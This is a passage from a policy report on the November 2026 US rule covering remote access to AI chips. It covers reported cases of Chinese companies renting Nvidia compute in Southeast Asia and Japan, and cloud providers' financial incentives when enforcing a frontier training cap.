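A Chinese company can therefore still rent a large cluster in the United States without a licence under this rule, although other laws forbid helping foreign militaries or weapons programmes. A January 2024 BIS proposal would have required American providers to identify such customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but it never took effect. The Remote Access Security Act could restrict these rentals, since the Institute for Security and Technology says the act is meant to bring some foreign use of US-hosted compute under export controls.

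The US has some reason to set stricter rules for data centres abroad than for those at home. A provider can end a rental at any time, which Egan and Heim gave as a reason against a blanket ban. Investigators can also get an American provider's records with a court order, while chips in Johor are harder to supervise and easier to move. Still, the difference is odd if the government wants to know what restricted companies are training.

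For a general training cap, the gap matters much more. BIS could in principle write a similar rule barring anyone from supplying chips to a foreign data centre that lets any customer exceed a cap. But it could not use export law this way against a company that buys chips in the United States, trains on them there and never exports them. Most of the largest known clusters, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX use, are in the United States, so the export rule's method would work best in the countries where the least frontier training happens.

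### The penalty is the loss of chips

BIS has little direct power over a Malaysian or Japanese cloud company. It can't inspect the company's buildings without permission or order it to close an account, but it can stop the company from getting more chips. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because they are made using American technology, and the November rule keeps this claim worldwide. The rule also removes the usual exception for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. A cloud company that loses access to those chips can keep running its existing machines, but its competitors will soon have faster ones.

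This threat is probably strong for a neocloud that plans to expand, because its lenders and future customers expect it to keep buying hardware and Nvidia has few real rivals outside China. It is weaker for a company that needs no more chips, or for one whose owners set it up to serve a single Chinese customer and are willing to abandon it.

The 90-day clause shows how the method works when there is no new shipment to control. If a data centre starts serving a restricted company after receiving its chips, BIS can treat the change of use as a new transfer within the country, which needs a licence. If the data centre was already serving such a company, its use hasn't changed, so BIS threatens its future supplies instead. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave restricted companies remote access. If BIS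 acts on those claims, it may have to explain why firms should have known that providing this access was unlawful when BIS had said since 2009 that its regulations did not cover it.

BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. This is a cruder version of the chip club that Heim and colleagues imagined, with the US alone setting the terms. It can work as long as other countries have no good alternative to chips made with American technology.

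The threat of cutting off chip supplies could also help enforce a training cap. A few companies design nearly all the advanced chips sold outside China, and each could make the cloud providers it supplies promise to refuse training runs above the cap. But a cutoff is too blunt for everyday enforcement. A provider could lose all its future hardware over a mistake about one customer, and the cutoff would not stop a training run already under way on chips the provider has.

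### Support, criticism and legal doubt

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The basic argument for the rule is that if a company may not buy 10,000 chips because of the models it might train, it makes little sense to let it rent them.

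The rule is a little more lenient than that argument implies. Under the policy BIS set in January, a restricted company that wanted to buy chips for use outside China faced a presumption of denial. A data centre that wants to rent those chips to the same company gets a case-by-case review. How strict the rule is will depend on how many of these licences BIS grants, and BIS had published no figures in the rule's first weeks.

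Much of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. BIS also skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect, which the 2018 law allows. The timing drew attention because the rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, though BIS did not cite that case as the reason.

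Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five, and asks whether better enforcement of existing rules would have achieved as much as new licences. The question is fair because officials now have to judge licence applications, read monthly reports from American companies and find out which customers use data centres across Southeast Asia. Customers can change their names faster than an agency can investigate them. Requiring chip sellers to do much of the checking reduces BIS's work, but sellers earn more when they find nothing wrong.

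BIS's legal authority also remains in doubt. IAPS argues that the agency's opinions leave its power over cloud services unclear and that Congress should settle the matter. A company challenging the rule could cite the House's vote to give BIS this power as evidence that BIS did not already have it. BIS could reply that it is licensing only the movement and use of chips, which the 2018 law plainly permits, and not cloud services. That reply is strongest for new shipments and weaker when a data centre signs up another customer to use chips it already has.

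BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres with existing Chinese customers will need a licence four weeks later, so many will probably have to apply for one, or drop those customers, before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or how it adds up their chips.

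## Cases of offshore rental and concealed customers

Before the November 2026 rule took effect, Chinese companies rented advanced American chips abroad in large numbers. Since 2025, journalists have described five such arrangements in some detail. Three appear to have been lawful, and one is legally unclear. The largest, at the Singapore company Megaspeed, is under US criminal investigation. No court has found a breach in any of the five.

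These customers were getting round export controls, under which a customer gains by concealing that it is Chinese. A developer facing a training cap could copy most of their methods, but it would gain by concealing that several apparent customers were all the same developer.

### How a deal falls between two countries' rules

A single rental can involve four countries: one where the chips are, one where the provider is based, one where the customer is based, and one whose technology went into the chips. A law usually applies through one or two of these links, so the parties can often arrange the deal to fall outside it, a practice lawyers call jurisdictional arbitrage.

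| What the rule depends on | US example | How a Chinese customer could stay outside it |
|---|---|---|
| where the chips are | controls of October 2022 | use a data centre in Malaysia |
| where the buyer has its headquarters | rule of October 2023, in force from that November | let a local company buy the chips, and rent them |
| where the provider is based | cloud proposal of January 2024, never in force | rent from a provider that isn't American |
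| whose technology is in the chips | US authority over foreign-made chips | rent, since the controls covered sales and shipments |
| where the cloud customer has its headquarters | rule of November 2026 | rent through a front company |

Of the parties in the table, only the front company has to lie. The others can sign honest contracts, and a regulator who read all of them would find nothing to prosecute. When the US tied its rule to the location of the cloud customer's headquarters, it closed the honest routes for large rentals abroad but left open the one that relies on a front company lying.

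A national training cap would have similar gaps. If an American cap applied only to data centres on American soil, an American developer could rent servers in Malaysia. If it applied only to American providers, the developer could use a Japanese one. A cap that applied to American developers wherever they trained would cover both cases, but the government would then need records from providers it doesn't regulate.

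### Rentals in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia

The simplest case is a lawful rental in Jakarta. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100 generation and belong to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of November 2025, the Californian server maker Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat before Indosat bought the servers. Indosat then paid about $100 million for 32 racks of 72 chips each and had them in place by October 2025.

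Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was lawful. Aivres was an American company selling to an Indonesian one, and the chips stayed in Jakarta. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* wrongly reports that they were in China. INF Tech said it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks, and Nvidia said its compliance team clears partners before they receive shipments.

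This deal was small by frontier standards, but its chips are equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, roughly seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. At 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

Tencent's reported rental in Japan is larger and was reportedly made through a third party. Datasection, a Tokyo company that used to sell data analytics and marketing services, began renting out AI chips in September 2025. According to Wccftech, the Financial Times reported that one customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for much of Datasection's stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips, and that people familiar with the deal identified the customer as Tencent.

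Datasection names the third party in its accounts, a Tokyo intermediary called NauNau Japan, but not the customer. NauNau accounted for ¥30.5 billion of Datasection's ¥33.6 billion in revenue for the year to March 2026, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Citing confidentiality, Datasection describes the company behind NauNau only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Asked about Tencent, its chief executive replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. The rental broke none of the rules then in force, according to an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025). By May 2026, Datasection was running 20,180 chips in Japan, Australia and Thailand.

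ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned a larger project in Malaysia, also apparently lawful at the time. It was working with Aolani, a cloud company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, again citing the Journal. A group of investors set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and it had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani said that it follows all export rules and that its customers don't own the chips or have any claim on them. Nvidia said that the rules "by design" allow companies to build clouds outside controlled countries.

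If Aolani installs everything, ByteDance will have the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s in one country, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks. ByteDance plans to use the chips for research and development and to serve customers outside China. 3DTested's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that both companies increasingly train their most advanced models in leased data centres in Southeast Asia.

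In the legally unclear case, also in Malaysia, Chinese engineers flew in with hard drives full of training data in March 2025, built AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, and planned to carry the models home, according to the Journal's account in Fortune (2025). A provider monitoring internet traffic would not detect training data or finished models carried by hand. Layers of intermediaries usually separate Chinese users from the American chipmakers, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is breaking a rule, according to the Journal's story as excerpted in Mint.

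### Megaspeed

The alleged breach involving Megaspeed is by far the largest known case. Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. In 2023, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Alice Huang, who later became Megaspeed's chief executive. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, more than half of them Blackwell, according to Bloomberg's analysis of customs data, as reported by Thairath Online.

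US officials have looked into whether some of those chips were smuggled on to China. Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company was generally lawful, but The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* notes that it can be unlawful if a company acts on a Chinese company's behalf. The legality of Megaspeed's rentals therefore depends largely on whether it bought chips for its own business and then found a customer, or bought them for a particular Chinese company.

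Alibaba is the most likely candidate. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a source quoted in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). The source said such prepayments are common between data-centre companies and their customers.

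Reuters has since reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They add up to $13.3 billion, but that total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping entries, so it is not a measure of completed sales. The details in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) make it possible to compare what Megaspeed bought with what Apex ordered:

- Apex's two largest refundable deposits, $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, come to about $3.4 million per system. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 Blackwell systems from Aivres for about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with extra components. Apex's deposits would therefore have covered roughly the whole price of similar hardware.
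- One agreement with Apex was for 2,248 "computing modules". The Malaysian subsidiary also ordered exactly 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres.
- Another agreement added 44,820 petaflops of capacity for Apex. Divided among the 249 Blackwell systems, that is exactly 180 petaflops each, the 16-bit speed of a 72-chip rack of that generation.

These matches suggest, but don't prove, that Megaspeed ordered at least some of its hardware specifically for Alibaba. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used the chips or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences. The records also don't show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

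Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the blacklisting of Apex. Nvidia says it is cooperating with investigators.

Governments were slow to act:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore police and customs open their own |
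| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US officials inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang |
| October 2025 | The New York Times publishes its investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies |

The American dates come mainly from the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), which the departments issued partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. Eight days earlier, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) had relayed a New York Times report making the claim in its title. The departments say the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection.

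According to the internal records, Megaspeed ordered the 249 Blackwell systems from Aivres in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Whether or not Aivres delivered, the order shows that one supplier's refusal achieves little if the customer can go to a reseller that still has stock.

### Front companies, resellers and the checks that exposed them

A shell company exists legally but does little business. An owner who wants to stay hidden can register one in a country that doesn't publish shareholders' names, and place further companies in other countries, so that each register shows only the next link in the chain. A reseller can hide a customer without such a chain, because the data centre's contract and invoices name the reseller instead of the customer.

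The corporate structures in these cases sometimes have ordinary purposes. Many honest investment funds use Cayman holding companies, as Aolani does. Alice Huang transferred her ownership of Megaspeed to a Singapore company, Swiftdata, in late 2023. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners form a web that "may have ties" to China, a weak conclusion after a long search. Megaspeed disclosed its seven foreign subsidiaries in its accounts, although the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) described the case as diversion through "a network of shell companies and subsidiaries".

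Investigators made progress by combining several kinds of record:

| Check | What it revealed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and addresses | Alibaba owns Apex, which is registered in a building that Alibaba leases | Chinese companies often have Singapore subsidiaries |
| Source of money | Apex paid in advance and held a claim on Megaspeed's equipment | data-centre customers often prepay |
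| Size of order against size of firm | two people in Megaspeed's office, nearly $2 billion of purchases | a cloud business needs few office staff |
| Imports against data-centre space | Megaspeed imported more than its declared sites seemed to need | some sites may be unfinished or undeclared |
| Actual users | no public answer | |

Tracing Megaspeed's financing revealed more about its link to Alibaba than checking its shareholders did. No public evidence so far shows that Alibaba owned any of Megaspeed, so a test based on a 25% shareholding would have missed the link. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found it in Malaysian company records, which show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment and other assets to Apex as security in June 2024. Culper Research, an investment firm, had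 pointed to the link in May 2026 and alleged that Alibaba was financing Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its allegation needed an independent check, which the company records partly provided.

Comparing an order with the size of the firm is easy, but it flags many honest companies. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware in operation when it planned to install $2.5 billion more, according to The Standard. Datasection's revenue rose more than tenfold in a year. Any neocloud that grows quickly looks like this, so a mismatch justifies asking who is paying but not refusing the order.

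Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials noticed a gap between Megaspeed's chip imports and its data-centre space. The gap could mean that chips had gone elsewhere, though it doesn't show where.

The same supplier, Aivres, sold servers to Megaspeed and Indosat and also sells to Aolani. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026) describes Aivres as the renamed US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023, while PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. A regulator with Aivres's order book could have found three of the largest rentals at once, which is easier than investigating every data centre in Southeast Asia. Nvidia now says it doesn't plan to sell to Aivres.

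None of these findings came from a provider's own customer checks. Megaspeed's contracts named Apex, and Aolani knew it was renting to ByteDance, so neither needed a better way to identify its customers. Neither had a legal duty to turn such customers away, and both would have lost a great deal of money by doing so. Know-your-customer rules help when a customer deceives its provider, but they help much less when the provider was set up to serve that customer or has grown rich by doing so. A training cap would face the same problem, so a regulator would need information from chip sellers, lenders and landlords as well as from the provider.

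### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

The four largest named cases give a rough minimum and a less certain total. The table counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.2 H100s. Its figures for Megaspeed are based on the assumption that half of Megaspeed's chips were Blackwell and the rest were about as fast as an H100.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 | 5,000 | lawful rental |
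| Tencent (reported), through Datasection | 20,180 | 45,000 | lawful rental |
| ByteDance, through Aolani in Malaysia | 36,000 planned | 81,000 | lawful rental when reported |
| Megaspeed, Malaysia and Indonesia | 136,000 | 220,000 | alleged breach |

INF Tech and Datasection account for about 50,000 H100e, assuming that Tencent uses nearly all of Datasection's chips. Adding Aolani and Megaspeed brings the total to about 350,000, if Aolani installs all its chips and Chinese customers use all the chips Megaspeed imported. According to the reports that IAPS cites, China could rent 670,000 H100e.

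The true figure is probably in the hundreds of thousands, because the named cases leave out Apex's other suppliers and many small deals. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre. An investor in the fund recalled being told to "move fast before the rules tighten up". Chinese companies owned about a million H100e at the end of 2025, so renting could add between a twentieth and two-thirds to that total.

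These numbers show that companies can get around a rule on chip sales on a very large scale. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many customers tried. Datasection publishes its main customer's name because it is publicly traded, and a private company with the same business might have stayed unnoticed. Reporters pursued Megaspeed much harder after learning of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

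Successful refusals are even harder to see. Nvidia decided in June 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed, but the US government confirmed this only 17 months later, and only because the case had become a scandal. A provider that turned away a suspicious customer would have had no reason to announce it, and the customer would have wanted to keep it secret.

Records of smuggling are similarly incomplete. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It believes its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, since it counted only chips named in the available documents. Megaspeed's imports were worth more than 300 times as much, but the difference may mostly reflect which transactions leave public records.

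### How host governments have responded

Malaysia and Singapore have acted against false paperwork and the onward shipment of chips, but have done much less about renting. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was checking the reports about Chinese engineers. The next month, after US pressure over smuggling, Malaysia began requiring permits to ship high-performance American chips onward, according to The Decoder. The permit rule doesn't affect Chinese companies that use the chips in Malaysia.

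Malaysia also has a lot to lose. It is one of the world's fastest-growing data-centre markets, and Megaspeed's records include an agreement to pay one Malaysian landlord, YTL, $897 million over seven years.

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it does prosecute false statements made on its own territory. Its best-known server-fraud case began with an anonymous tip-off, not a foreign request (Fortune, March 2025). Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud in buying servers, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

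*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains why the Megaspeed case has been harder. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police suspected that they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. To test this, police needed records from the seller's country and the final destination. They asked the US several times for help with Supermicro, an American server maker, and received little. In February 2026, they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a warning for giving inaccurate information during the investigation and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

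Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for four months before it learned, on the day of the June 2025 inspection, that the US was also interested in the company. The two friendly governments were each looking for information that the other could help obtain.

After the blacklisting, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that companies must not use Singapore as a "conduit" to get around American controls. The reporter Wong Pei Ting (2026) writes in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the prime minister described a planned information-sharing mechanism so that "America can do its own enforcement". The mechanism would help Washington trace a company like Megaspeed, but it would not make an honestly declared rental an offence in Singapore. A foreign training cap would therefore have little force there unless Singapore adopted its own.

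## How providers have acted towards their own customers

Cloud companies have cut customers off, sometimes within days, but in every well-known case the customer brought in a tiny part of the provider's revenue. OpenAI accounts for about a ninth of Microsoft's revenue, so past cut-offs are a poor guide to what Microsoft would do if OpenAI broke a training cap. No provider is publicly known to have refused or limited a frontier training run because of its size or danger.

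The financial figures below matter most for a general training limit, because they concern American developers. Several of the cut-offs followed sanctions, which, like export controls, depend on who the customer is.

### What the largest customers are worth

| Provider | Customer | Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | revenue | 11% | quarter to September 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | contracted future revenue | about 45% | December 2025 |
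| Oracle | OpenAI | contracted future revenue | up to 57% | November 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Microsoft | revenue | about two-thirds | 2025 |
| CoreWeave | largest customer | contracted future revenue | at most 35% | end of 2025 |

Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), which cites Microsoft's quarterly filing. That was more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. The amount is growing quickly, as it was $24.1 billion in the whole of the previous financial year, according to *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026). It includes a share of OpenAI's own revenue as well as rent for chips.

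OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. The September balance equals about 66 days of billing at that quarter's rate. Microsoft would therefore have to enforce training limits on a customer that owes it a large sum.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's future business is larger. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that business customers had committed to pay $677 billion for services not yet delivered. On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft attributed about 45% of the total, then $625 billion, to OpenAI. The share has probably fallen since. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that the total had grown 84% in a year, but 25% without OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI's share was at least 32% in June, and about 37% if OpenAI had roughly $30 billion of commitments a year earlier.

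Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI, since by its own account nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies. Its AI business depends much more on OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) relays an estimate, based on Microsoft's filings, that OpenAI supplies around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Executives who run that business would have a strong reason to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

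Oracle depends on OpenAI more heavily. It reported $523 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of November 2025. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. If Oracle counted the whole contract, OpenAI made up 57% of the total. The contract would average $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue of $57.4 billion in the year to May 2025.

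CoreWeave has become less dependent on a single customer, although Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue, according to Circlo. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* states that no customer made up more than 35% of contracted future revenue at the end of the year, compared with 85% at the start. But total contracted revenue grew from about $15 billion to $66.8 billion over the year, so the largest customer's commitments could have risen from about $13 billion to as much as $23 billion while its share fell.

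Some providers also own stakes in developers they host. Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of it, without voting rights or a board seat. These stakes can noticeably affect a provider's profits. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investment in the third quarter of 2025, and Microsoft recorded one of $3.2 billion in the quarter to June 2026.

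### How enforcement could hurt the provider

When a provider stops a training run, its main financial risk is that the developer will take its next contract elsewhere. The provider loses little money directly. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs at most about $480 million at April 2026 rental prices, or 5% of what OpenAI pays Microsoft in a quarter.

Losing a customer hurts a provider less if it can easily rent the chips to somebody else. Microsoft could probably do so quickly. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the January call that demand still exceeded supply. A neocloud that borrowed to build for one customer is in a weaker position, because it must repay the loan even if the customer leaves. CoreWeave says it finances its growth around signed contracts, which protects it from overbuilding but makes each large contract harder to give up.

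A provider that owns a stake in a customer could reduce the value of that stake by suspending the customer's training run. In October 2025, Microsoft valued its stake in OpenAI, then about 27%, at roughly $135 billion. If news of a suspended run reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $13.5 billion on paper, more than OpenAI now pays it in a quarter. A provider with no stake, such as a small neocloud, has one less reason to ignore a violation. But a large shareholder may learn of a planned run earlier than a provider that only rents out compute, which could help a regulator if the shareholder were legally required to report it.

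Google rents chips to Anthropic while Google DeepMind trains models that compete with Anthropic's. If a classifier raised an ambiguous alarm, Google could delay Anthropic's next model for weeks and justify the delay as caution. Google's stake in Anthropic makes this less tempting but also gives Google a reason to be too lenient. Anthropic would have trouble trusting that Google had acted properly, even if it had.

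Microsoft has a similar conflict with OpenAI. In July it presented one of its own models as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on common Excel tasks, at much lower cost. Microsoft also already puts its own needs first when chips are scarce. Hood said on the January call that it supplies its Copilot products first, then its research teams, and gives the remainder to cloud customers. This is an ordinary business decision, but it would look very different if Microsoft also had the legal power to suspend a customer's training.

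A case from the market for AI models suggests that developers should take this risk seriously. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was supplying models, not chips, and did not claim to be enforcing any rule, but the case shows that an AI company will withdraw a service to avoid helping a rival.

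### Customers that providers have cut off

The causes in this table overlap, because a provider under public pressure usually finds a breach of its terms to point to.

| Customer | Main cause | Time to cut-off | Size beside the provider | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian companies (2024) | EU sanctions | about 3 months from the new rule | a small national market | lost cloud software |
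| Nayara Energy (2025) | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them | 4 days | very small | service back after 8 days |
| WikiLeaks (2010) | political pressure | about a day | tiny | moved to a Swedish host |
| Israeli military unit (2025) | press reports, then breach of terms | 7 weeks | one unit of a larger customer | reportedly moved its data first |
| Parler (2021) | breach of terms, under public pressure | about a day after final notice | tiny | offline for 5 weeks |
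| Deepfake makers on Google Colab (2022) | change of terms | at once | individuals | lost permission to use the service |

#### Legal orders

The withdrawals from Russia show how providers respond to a clear rule. After the invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, and Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers there. Many existing customers kept their service for two more years. In December 2023, the European Union banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies, effective 20 March 2024. Microsoft and Amazon then told Russian corporate customers that they would lose access to many cloud products. The United States introduced a similar ban in September 2024.

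The companies had to obey the same rule at about the same time, and they knew the date in advance. Three months' notice is reasonable for office software but would be useless for a training cap, because a customer could finish a large run before the deadline.

On 22 July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49%, four days after the EU put Nayara under sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July. Nayara runs about 8% of India's refining capacity, which makes it important to India even though it is a minor customer for Microsoft.

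#### Public pressure

On 1 December 2010, without a court order, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret US diplomatic cables days earlier. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked Amazon about the site the day before. Amazon denied that the government had prompted its decision and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material it had no right to.

The Israeli military unit's case is the most useful for judging a training cap, because Microsoft checked the accusation without reading the customer's data. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A Microsoft review published in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people. After the August report, Microsoft hired a law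 firm and examined its own business records, which supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Microsoft disabled a set of services for the unit, saying that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli defence ministry.

Microsoft's records of storage and use were enough to confirm a serious suspicion, but the company acted on them only after journalists with leaked documents had told it where to look. Its own employees had also been protesting for months. Enforcing a training cap would require someone to check such records before a scandal.

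The customer also had time to prepare. According to the Guardian, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first report. A partly trained AI model is far easier to move, because one the size of Llama 3 405B, with the extra data needed to resume training, takes up perhaps 6 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry that in about 80 minutes. If a provider warns a developer a week before suspending a run, the developer can keep everything it has trained so far.

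#### Breach of terms

Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, is the best-known case. Over several weeks, Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, it told Parler it would suspend the account the following night, and it did. Apple and Google had removed Parler from their app stores the same weekend. Parler returned on 15 February with a smaller host.

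Parler sued, arguing in part that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, noting that the contract allowed immediate suspension and that Parler had not denied breaking the terms. A provider using standard terms can therefore suspend a customer within a day and has a good chance of winning in court. Amazon's cloud business took in $45.4 billion in 2020, so losing Parler cost it almost nothing. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts and can ask for much more protection.

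Google has also restricted one kind of AI training, on a very small scale. In May 2022 it banned making deepfakes on Colab, a service that gives individuals free or cheap time on AI chips. The ban applied regardless of how much compute was used. People who ran a popular deepfake program saw a warning that they might lose access, so Google's software could evidently recognise the program. Companies that rent out whole machines usually can't do this.

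These cases are a skewed sample, because providers close many accounts for fraud, spam or unpaid bills without publicity, and a large customer may back down after a private warning. Still, a cut-off that seriously damaged a frontier developer would be hard to hide, and none is publicly known.

### Refusals of frontier training

Providers turn down large AI contracts for commercial reasons. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that "each time we say no", he felt better the next day, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He was explaining why Microsoft would not let outside demand crowd out its own research and its other customers.

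Such decisions affect where a developer trains but have not stopped it from training. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 it exchanged that exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity. This let OpenAI turn to other providers for capacity Microsoft didn't want to build, and it did. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal as well, while OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

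That agreement does limit training compute, but the limit applies to the provider, Microsoft. Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds if it used OpenAI's technology to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most valuable work) before an expert panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached it. The companies described the thresholds as well above the size of the leading systems of the day. Two rivals were able to write a compute cap into a commercial contract. They did so to protect OpenAI's property, and each had a strong interest in monitoring the other.

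### What would change the incentives

#### Fines larger than the relationship

A provider that thinks only about money will refuse a forbidden run if

chance of being caught × fine > expected loss from refusing.

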